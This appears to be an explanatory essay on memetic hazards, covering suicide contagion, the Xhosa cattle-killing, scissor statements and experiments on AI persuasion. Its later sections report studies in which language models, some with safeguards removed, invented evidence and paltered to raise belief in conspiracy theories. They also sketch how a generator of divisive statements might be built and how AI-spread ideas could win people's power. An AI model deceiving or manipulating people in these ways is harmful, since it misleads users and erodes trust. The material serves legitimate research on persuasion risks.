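Some stories may have the opposite effect. Researchers named this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself but is persuaded not to. Trials have tested it by randomly assigning people either a story about someone who came through a suicidal crisis or a story on an unrelated subject. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined six of these trials, with data from 569 vulnerable people.

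Those who received the hopeful story had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The trials assigned stories at random, so they are better evidence of cause than the studies of celebrity deaths. But they lasted at most four weeks and measured suicidal thoughts, not deaths. They also found no clear change in people's willingness to seek help.

Many countries now have guidelines that advise journalists to avoid sensational coverage and details of method, and to include information about where to get help. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, news stories were 56% more likely to include accurate information about suicide and prevention, 33% more likely to leave out the method, and 16% more likely to avoid blaming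 a death on a single cause.

It is less clear whether the guidelines save lives. Only three studies looked at deaths, and together they found 3% fewer suicides, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The largest fall was in Austria, especially in regions where the people who wrote the guidelines worked closely with the media. Guidelines for editors also don't apply to private conversations, which is one reason suicides linked to chatbots are a different problem.

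### How severe the two cases are

The two cases have similar depth, because both can end in death, but they differ on most of the other factors.

| Factor | Xhosa cattle-killing | Suicide contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exposed people harmed | Most people in the worst-hit chiefdoms | Roughly one in several hundred thousand |
| Depth of harm | Starvation, destitution and loss of land | Death |
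| Duration | Deaths and lasting loss of independence | Permanent |
| Breadth of the susceptible population | One society under extreme pressure | Vulnerable people in many countries |
| Reproduction number | Above 1 for much of a year | Probably well below 1 |

In the invented country above, it would take about 300 celebrity suicides for contagion to cause 40,000 deaths, as many as the cattle-killing did. Contagion could eventually cause that many deaths over decades and across many countries, since it can begin without an epidemic or a conquest.

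The cattle-killing also did great harm to what the Xhosa held in common. They had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years. The famine broke that resistance, and the Cape government gave away almost all the remaining Xhosa land. Unbelievers lost their country too, even though they had kept their cattle.

Suicide contagion spreads mainly through broadcasting. A celebrity's suicide may lead to many others, but few of the people who die are famous, and ordinary coverage of suicide has no clear effect on the number of suicides. The chain therefore usually seems to stop after one step, until news of another celebrity's suicide starts another.

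### Why few beliefs destroy their holders

Nobody seems to believe in Nongqawuse's prophecy today. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that we should expect this. Ideas have always needed living people to remember and repeat them, so an idea that destroys the people who believe it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit thinks the worst of the ideologies that last tend to direct their harm at other groups.

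He borrows this argument from the study of disease. A germ that kills too quickly has little time to infect anyone else, so there is a trade-off between how badly it harms its host and how well it spreads. For ideas, the trade-off becomes clearer if the number of contacts in the earlier formula is split into two parts:

*Reproduction number = people told per day × days spent telling them × chance that each adopts*

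Take three invented creeds, each of which convinces one in ten of the people who hear about it.

| What the creed demands | People told per day | Days spent telling them | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small donation | 0.1 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Leaving work to preach | 0.5 | 60 | 3 |
| Destroying all food at once | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The second creed spreads best, even though it hurts its followers more than the first. The trade-off therefore works only against ideas whose harm stops people from passing them on.

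The timing of the harm also matters. If followers of the third creed could keep preaching for 50 days before hunger stopped them, its reproduction number would be 5. Something similar happened to the Xhosa. Believers had meat while they killed their herds, and the worst of the famine came months later, after most people had joined.

The Xhosa case doesn't fit Kulveit's argument perfectly. He writes that the belief died with the community it destroyed, but most Xhosa survived, and one reader pointed out that there are now more than nine million of them. The movement ended when the last predicted date passed and the dead had not risen. People can abandon a belief because they see it fail, so the death of its holders isn't the only protection against it. This second protection works best when the belief makes a clear prediction and the damage is easy to see.

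Parts of the belief also survived. Peires traces a tradition of prophecy about a coming redeemer that began before the cattle-killing and remained strong well into the twentieth century. But the late nineteenth-century prophecy he quotes is about peace after a time of conflict and includes no instruction to destroy food. This fits the trade-off fairly well, since the hope survived without the instruction that had made it deadly.

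Xhosa history gives little support to the idea that cultures that survive such disasters might develop defences, such as customs that make people suspicious of prophets who demand everything they own. That idea also goes a step beyond Kulveit's argument. Nxele had promised that the dead would rise, and they had not. He drowned while escaping from prison, yet people still expected him to return more than thirty years later, and his failure did not protect them from Nongqawuse.

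### When the limit weakens

How much harm an idea can do and still survive depends partly on how it passes between people. If a belief passes only from parents to children, its holders have to live long enough to raise children who share it. When a belief passes between strangers, its holders only have to live long enough to tell someone else, so it can ruin a whole generation and still reach new people elsewhere. Faster communication between strangers therefore weakens the limit on how harmful a surviving belief can be.

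The limit is even weaker when something other than the person who holds the idea spreads it. When a celebrity dies by suicide, the death itself leads newspapers and broadcasters to spread the story. Dawkins's example of martyrdom works the same way.

Kulveit mainly worries that AI could become another such carrier. A virus that lives mainly in one species can be extremely deadly to a second species it infects only occasionally, because its survival doesn't depend on the second species. In the same way, an idea that spread mainly between AI systems could be very bad for people and still thrive.

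He gives a harmless early example from 2024, when Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an old Reddit joke. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when they recommended glue. People would be unlikely to settle on that recipe by themselves, because they would taste the result.

Kulveit does not think mass self-destruction is the most likely danger. He worries more about ideas that persuade people to hand over money and power, such as the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors. One reader suggested that spiralism, a quasi-religious belief about AI consciousness, already fits this pattern.

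### Objections to Kulveit's argument

One reader objected that, by this argument, world culture should have evolved to destroy the Xhosa, since most ideas don't need Xhosa people to spread, but it has not. Another reader replied that ideas that don't depend on a group may spread equally well whether or not they harm it. Removing a limit on harm makes very harmful ideas possible, but they would become common only if harming people helped ideas spread, or came along with something that did.

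AI systems also still depend on people to build chips and keep data centres running. An idea that killed those people would eventually stop the machines that carried it. This protection would weaken if robots took over the work, and it does little against ideas that merely make people poorer or less free.

Social media is a useful comparison because platforms already spread ideas regardless of whether those ideas benefit the people who believe them. One commenter thought the consequences had been bad but not catastrophic, and expected much the same from AI. The commenter put the chance that harmful ideas spread by AI will threaten humanity's future at perhaps 10%, if people have trustworthy AI advisers to help them resist manipulation. That number is a guess, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume the worst.

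Other readers argued that AI culture could take over human lives only if AIs became superhumanly persuasive, and that people who still controlled wealth could protect themselves. Kulveit replied that wealth offers little protection, because culture shapes what people want to do with it. He also thinks ordinary persuasion could be enough, citing the philosopher Will MacAskill, who helped persuade many people to devote their money and careers to unselfish causes.

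## Scissor statements: an imagined AI that writes sentences to divide people

The Xhosa prophecy caused a famine and also set believers against unbelievers. Scott Alexander's short story "Sort by Controversial" (2018) imagines an AI whose output only turns people against each other. It writes "scissor statements", sentences that seem obviously true to half a group and obviously false to the rest, and the group breaks apart arguing about them.

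Nobody has shown that a sentence this powerful exists, but engineers have already built much of the technology in the story. Experiments also suggest that hostile posts make people like their political opponents slightly less.

### What happens in the story

A software company trains a neural network on Reddit, a forum site where users vote comments up or down. Reddit can sort comments by how controversial they are, and the network learns to predict that ranking. A programmer called Shiri tests it on an archive of 1.7 billion comments, and it produces controversial-sounding scenarios about American politics.

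Then the team members try the network on themselves. In an excerpt that the blog Boing Boing reprinted, the narrator reads a sentence about how to design the company's code. He thinks the plan is so bad that Shiri, whose first language isn't English, must have misunderstood it. She thinks it is plainly right and more or less what the company already does. They ask two senior programmers next door. One agrees with the narrator and the other with Shiri, and soon all four are fighting and go to find their boss. The quarrel leads to a firing, and the former colleagues end up trying to ruin each other.

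A scissor statement spreads because people disagree about it. Someone who can't believe what a colleague has just said about it shows it to a third person to settle the argument. Spreading this way makes it a memetic hazard in the strict sense, which Roko's basilisk mostly isn't. In the story, reading a scissor statement off a list is harmless, and the harm starts only when people discuss it.

The term has since become looser. LessWrong's *Scissors Statements* applies it to any sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreement. Gizmodo's *Scissor Statements* gives the example of proposing "a progressive tax on personal attractiveness". Most readers would recognise that as bait, whereas in the story neither side sees anything to argue about until the other side speaks. Readers of the story often compare this to a photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white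 and gold.

| Example | Splits people | People care strongly | Each side is surprised by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar slogan about abortion | Yes | Yes | No |
| The photograph of the dress | Yes | No | Yes |
| A claim about the nature of conscious experience | Yes | Rarely | Often |
| A scissor statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Examples with two of the three properties are easy to find, but nobody has published a convincing one with all three. Alexander describes his programming sentence without printing it.

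### What the machine would need

The story requires a numerical score for how much a sentence divides people, a generator that writes candidate sentences, and a process that repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring ones. Language models are excellent generators and selecting the best of many drafts is routine, but the score is less plausible.

Votes can show that readers split, and the number of angry replies roughly indicates how much they care. Neither shows whether the two sides surprised each other or whether anyone stopped speaking to a friend. A network trained on past controversies will also tend to find sentences that resemble them. One reader joked about this in *Sort By Controversial* (2019), a MetaFilter discussion of the story.

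Generating many sentences helps little if the score used to pick the most divisive one is inaccurate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences whose true power to divide follows a bell curve. If the score were perfect, the chosen sentence would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the score had a correlation of only 0.3 with the truth, the chosen sentence would on average be about 1 standard deviation above, a level that about one in six of the drafts would reach. Writing a million sentences would raise that to only about 1.5, while improving the correlation to 0.9 would raise it to 2.9 with the original thousand.

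In *Real Life Sort by Controversial*, a LessWrong user asked a free version of ChatGPT to write scissor statements. Commenters thought the results just took sides in well-known controversies, in somewhat obnoxious language. The user then spent an hour trying to improve a single statement and could still see ways to make it better by hand. Models have improved enormously since then, so this is weak evidence about what they could write now, but better writing alone would not solve the problem of the score.

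### A machine that writes for agreement

The closest real system, the Habermas Machine, is meant to bring people together rather than divide them. Researchers at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In 2019, a MetaFilter reader had suggested that somebody should research something similar, "peace unicorns", or statements that would unite people.

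Each member of a group writes down an opinion on a social or political question. The model drafts a statement that it predicts they will all endorse, the members criticise it, and the model revises it. Over successive rounds of human feedback, Tessler and colleagues trained the model to maximise the group's approval. They used a reward model, which learns to predict how people will rate a statement.

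The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the AI's statements to ones written by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often moved towards a shared view after using the AI mediator, which left their groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that sharing opinions alone did not have this effect.

The system therefore had a generator, a score and repeated selection, and together they changed what people thought about divisive subjects. Someone who wanted scissor statements would have to change the score to reward sentences that half the group endorses and the other half rejects, which is a fairly small technical change. Just reversing the goal would not work, because it would also reward sentences that everybody hates.

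Feedback would be a bigger obstacle. People can rate their approval of a statement within minutes, and approval was the researchers' goal. A ruined friendship may take weeks to show, and no website records which sentence caused it. An AI trained only on immediate disagreement might produce sentences that people argue about for an afternoon and then forget.

It is also unclear how well the Habermas Machine's success generalises. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well language models perform such tasks. The result needs independent replication. Getting people to endorse the same paragraph also achieves less than helping them learn to get along. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the findings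 are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation.

### What hostile posts do to readers

Tests of divisive content on real social media are rare because, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains, they generally need the platform's cooperation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) avoided the need for cooperation by using a browser extension that re-ordered people's feeds on X as they loaded.

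A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of them counted as divisive. The experiment involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans and lasted ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. After three days of normal use, the extension changed some people's feeds for seven days. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

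| | Fewer divisive posts | More divisive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure, compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The effects were similar for both parties. Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes two degrees sound large, but a year of altered feeds would not necessarily have fifty times the effect. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. Participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so the study cannot show how long the change lasted. Divisive posts made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey.

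Ordinary ranking algorithms may already favour such posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 users of Twitter (now X), which ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, share or linger. The researchers compared the first ten posts each user would have seen under this ranking with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed.

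Compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's ranking selected political posts that were 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other side and 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Reading the selected posts made users feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents, and users said they valued these posts less than the ones in the chronological feed. So an algorithm can increase division without anyone intending it, because its score rewards attention.

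Letting users choose may not solve this. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from posts that users said they wanted. It contained less hostility overall, but nearly all of the reduction was in attacks on the user's own side rather than on the other side.

Other experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, detected no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between parties (Guess and colleagues, 2023, cited by Milli and colleagues). Stanford (2025) reports that the researchers behind the X experiment considered earlier interventions, such as showing posts in chronological order, too blunt. This could plausibly explain the lack of a detected effect, since chronological feeds still contain plenty of hostile posts, but the evidence for a real effect is still weaker than one striking result suggests.

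### AI-written posts in 2026

The posts in those experiments mostly came from ordinary users. Recent studies of AI writing suggest that models can strengthen people's positions while making them sound more polite, which is almost the opposite of what a scissor statement does.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) gives examples of language models rewriting people's posts with a bias towards one side. In one, a user wrote sarcastically that wanting a better world apparently made her ugly, and tagged the post as feminist. A classifier placed it at 0.704 on a scale from 0 (against feminism) to 1 (in favour). The AI's version was warm and proud, and scored 0.965. A post supporting Donald Trump went from 0.709 to 0.982 and also became more upbeat. These are chosen examples, so they do not show how large the change usually is.

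*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found a similar pattern in comments on a real platform. AI-assisted replies tended to affirm the position of whatever they answered, and positions on the platform moved further apart. But the discussion also became more civil, even in comments people wrote without AI.

A simulation in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) hints at how deliberate hostility affects readers. AI agents with different opinions about remote work read a post that argued for it. Those who disagreed moved towards the post author's opinion by 0.23 on average, and by only 0.06 when the post also dismissed anyone who thought otherwise as not paying attention. The insult made the post less persuasive, but on average it did not push opponents further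 away. People may react differently, because they have pride and language models may only imitate it.

None of these three studies had an AI try to divide real people. Such an experiment would be hard to justify ethically, so the most direct evidence about scissor statements may never exist.

### Whether one sentence could divide a society

Several MetaFilter readers thought the story reversed cause and effect. The narrator treats real American controversies as scissor statements, including the one over Colin Kaepernick, a football player who knelt during the national anthem. One reader replied that people already disagreed, and that Kaepernick became a convenient symbol for their existing hostility. Another pointed out that in 1863, the claim that black people should be enslaved would have counted as a scissor statement. Americans fought over slavery because of what it did to people and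 who profited from it, and rewording the claim would not have reconciled them.

That example also shows that division is not always harmful. A society that avoided every divisive sentence would have kept slavery longer. One reader worried that commentators would use the idea of scissor statements to dismiss justified anger.

The X experiment roughly indicates how little effect a single post has. Participants shown more divisive posts saw about 11 extra a day, or 76 over the week, and their feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.48 degrees on a 100-degree scale, or about 0.03 degrees per post. A post a hundred times more powerful would still move its readers by only about 3 degrees. The average could be misleading because, as Milli and colleagues note, a few memorable posts may account for most of the effect. But even those posts were about a conflict that Americans had lived with for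 years.

Repetition and an existing grievance probably matter more than perfect wording. The Xhosa case fits this, because the prophecy divided people who were already desperate, and the quarrel had months to grow. An AI could supply the repetition through many coordinated accounts, and it could search for grievances that people have not yet noticed they have. Finding such hidden grievances is what would make the story's machine new, but there is less evidence that an AI could do this.

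### How a group is harmed when its members are not

The programmers in the story lose the ability to work together, but they keep their sanity, their health and their ability to write code. Each holds an opinion about software that would be harmless if everyone shared it. Assessing each programmer separately would therefore miss most of the damage.

A team of 10 people contains 45 pairs of colleagues. If a sentence splits the team into two groups of five, 25 of those pairs are on opposite sides. An eight-to-two split still divides 16 pairs. In an organisation of 100 people split evenly, 2,500 of 4,950 pairs are on opposite sides. Many of those people never work together, but one broken working relationship between two departments can delay everyone who depends on it.

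Across a whole country, the damage would mostly be what Bostrom calls a norm hazard. People accept losing an election partly because they expect the winners to give up power if they lose the next one. If each side becomes slightly more convinced that the other would cheat, it starts to look like self-defence to cheat first, even though no voter's views have changed much.

Readers may even enjoy the process. In the Twitter study, the engagement ranking made users angrier, but also slightly happier and slightly more positive about their own side. Readers may also not notice any effect. In the X experiment, 74% of participants, including those in the control groups, reported no effect on their experience of the site.

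## Experiments in which AI talks people into conspiracy theories

Several teams have had an AI argue for false claims, though no researcher has had one try to divide real people. In experiments with almost 4,000 Americans, a five-to-ten-minute conversation with an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory made people noticeably more confident in it. When the AI argued against the theory, it lowered people's confidence by about as much.

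An idea is a memetic hazard in the strict sense only if people pass it on. The last of these experiments also measured whether people would pass the theory on, and mostly they would not. Few other studies have measured belief and sharing in the same people.

### Debunking came first

These experiments use a method first developed to talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This challenged a common view in psychology that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs.

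Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, doubted that last point. He noted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and he thought the needs behind that belief were as strong as ever.

*Science*, which had published the study, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had told the journal that the article and the published analysis applied the screening rules differently. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 believers, which still showed a reduction of about 20%.

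Other evidence also suggests that the effect is real. A separate team found that chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026). Debunking also seems to work on very new theories. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot could counter these beliefs even though investigators still knew little.

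### Arguing for the theory instead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reversed the method in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They first released the paper as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

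The first of four studies used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third used the standard version with instructions to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used four leading models of the time with their normal safeguards. The instructions in every study but the third allowed the models to invent evidence.

The table shows the average change in belief for every model except GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracies.

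| Model | Participants | Change after arguing for | Change after arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Part of 1,272 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Part of 1,272 | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Part of 1,272 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

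In the first two studies, the difference between promoting and debunking was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

Participants in the first study started at about 55, so the average person in the promotion group finished at about 69. That is a move from "unsure" to "probably", well short of conviction. Promotion moved only 7% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 16% for debunking. In one of the most extreme cases, from the second study, a participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. The participant then wrote about standing up to people in power.

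People liked the chatbot that misled them. In the first study, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale), and said it gave them more new information and felt more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. This difference was small, and in the second study it was not quite statistically significant. People may simply find it more pleasant to talk to a chatbot that agrees with a suspicion they already half hold, but their ratings show little sign that they noticed they had been misled.

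Susceptibility was broad, and politics, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict whose beliefs would shift. People who trusted AI more shifted further, whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory, while frequent users of AI shifted less. Costello and colleagues estimated the total gap between the effects of promotion and debunking at 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most persuadable quarter.

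### Correction worked, at least immediately

Before participants in the promotion groups left, the researchers told them the AI had probably given them false information. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript, then rebutted each false claim. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people about 6 points less confident in the conspiracy theory than when they arrived. The participant whose belief in the aircraft theory had reached 99% ended at 10%.

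This result is better than the retraction research Aird cites would suggest, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The correction came within minutes, answered the exact claims the person had heard, and included an admission of deception. Outside an experiment, somebody first has to find out that the conversation took place. The researchers also did not check whether the correction's effect lasted.

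The correction was ethically necessary, but because every participant received it, nobody knows how long the planted beliefs would have lasted without it.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third study, instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In promotion conversations, 5.9% of claims were clearly false, compared with 22.8% for standard GPT-4o without the instruction.

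Two things weakened the promotion. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory as instructed, but its effect was only 64% as large as before. By rough arithmetic, weaker arguments explain about 4 of the 7 points that promotion lost, and the model's failure to comply explains the other 3.

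So accuracy did not make the model harmless. It could still select suggestive facts, leave out context, and combine true statements to imply something false, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". Paltering is a harder problem than lying because a fact-checker who examines each sentence will find little wrong.

The fourth study supports the same conclusion. Fact-checkers' software rated 88.6% of Gemini's pro-conspiracy claims false, 82.1% of Grok's and 40.7% of Claude's, yet Claude changed people's beliefs the most. This shows that a model can be very persuasive without lying most of the time. It doesn't show that lying makes a model less persuasive, because the study compared only three models and their margins of error overlapped.

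When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 instead argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points among people assigned to hear the case for it. Only 3.6% of the model's claims in those conversations were false. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, but the other three companies' models show that models don't resist it by default. Anyone who can remove a model's safeguards, as the researchers did in the first study, can also remove this protection.

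### Believing without sharing

In the fourth study, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five language models scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The researchers counted a post as public support if it favoured the theory and its writer was more likely than not to share it.

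Debunking changed these posts a great deal. The share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2 points. Promotion did much less:

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in share who would post in support |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.8 points (not quite significant) |
| Grok 4 | +8.5 points (not quite significant) |
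| Gemini 3 Pro | +4.1 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.8 points |

In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. Beliefs changed by almost the same amount in both groups, so the gap has some other cause, most likely concern about reputation. A person can privately think a theory is probably true and still not want to be publicly associated with it. Consistent with this, debunking made people more cautious about posting even when their own beliefs had not changed.

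The people in this study kept quiet about an idea they had started to accept, which is nearly the opposite of what happened with Gxabagxaba, the Xhosa councillor who killed his cattle without believing the prophets.

A person can therefore come to believe a conspiracy theory without spreading it. Taken at face value, Claude's figure means that 100 conversations produce about 9 extra people willing to post. For the next round of believers to be as large as the first, each of those 9 would have to convince about 11 others. Someone whose post had 200 readers would have to convince more than one in twenty of them, using a few sentences rather than the roughly 2,600 words that the models in this study typically wrote. If each of the 9 convinced only two people, the reproduction number would be less than 0.2.

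This evidence has limitations. The posts were imaginary, and people may say things to a partner or in a private group that they would never post. The participants also started out undecided, whereas in real life a small number of enthusiasts probably do much of the spreading. Finally, the chatbot was told only to argue that the theory was true, not to persuade anyone to spread it.

A low reproduction number also matters less for a chatbot that can plant the same belief in many users directly.

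### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Two large studies published in December 2025 help explain these results, although both were about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group.

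The accepted manuscript, also by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, gives a baseline for each technique they tried:

| Technique | Extra effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 8.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Training a model with ten times more computing power (prediction) | +1.6 | 10.6 |
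| Giving the model personal information about the user | +0.4 | 8.5 |

Personal information never added more than one point under any of the three methods tested, which is surprising given how much people worry about AI that tailors its arguments to each voter. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. These systems knew only a few facts about each person, such as age, politics and reasons for an opinion, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that remembers months of private conversation.

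Choosing among drafts is the more worrying technique. A machine for writing scissor statements would also have to score drafts and pick the best, but persuasion is easy to score because people can report their opinion as soon as a conversation ends. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. Using it to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted to spread a harmful idea would therefore not need a leading company's model or permission.

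Most of the methods that made the models more persuasive worked by adding information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These methods also tended to make the models less accurate. The most persuasive setup that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found had an effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were false, compared with an average of 16%. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

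The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because the model soon runs out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. That seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where forcing the model to be accurate made it less persuasive. The difference is probably due to the topics, since there are plenty of true arguments on both sides of a dispute about tax, but far fewer for the claim that the Moon landings were faked.

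The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds changed people's preferences more than political advertising usually does. According to Nature Asia (2025), models that supported right-wing candidates made less accurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful.

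### How newer models compare with expert persuaders

The effects have grown since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who had a talent for persuasion. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Across 18,978 conversations, the AI shifted political attitudes far more than any group of humans did. Its effect was about 14 points in the first two of the four experiments.

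| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |

The AI did better than the debaters because it wrote more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's information that was wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt lied to.

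This advantage matters for memetic hazards because it does not depend on special insight into human psychology. To match the AI, a person would need encyclopedic knowledge and the ability to type several thousand words a minute.

### How long the effects last

Persuasion fades, but not completely. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the *Nature* study, about a third remained after more than a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, contacting their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

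If a planted conspiracy belief faded at the same rate, the 13.6-point increase would shrink to about 5 points after a month and 2 after ten months. The figures could be higher, since the effects of debunking held up well for two months and people hear more counterarguments in daily life to their views on tax or immigration than to a theory about a cover-up. They could also be lower, for example if friends laughed at the theory.

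### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion need not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI made them 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

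The AI changed opinions most when it used facts, but this approach produced the fewest signatures. The approach that produced the most signatures let the model combine several techniques, such as helping people plan the next step, starting with small commitments, and appealing to emotion. It worked mainly on people who already supported the cause.

This is the main reason to doubt that planted beliefs will always stay private. An AI trying to spread an idea could find people who already half believed it and ask them to do one small thing, such as forwarding a message, without having to strengthen their belief. But the petitions were for respectable causes, and signing one carries little of the embarrassment that seems to stop people from posting about conspiracies.

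One of the 2026 experiments also tested persuasion to give money. Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, Claude raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Doubts about the evidence

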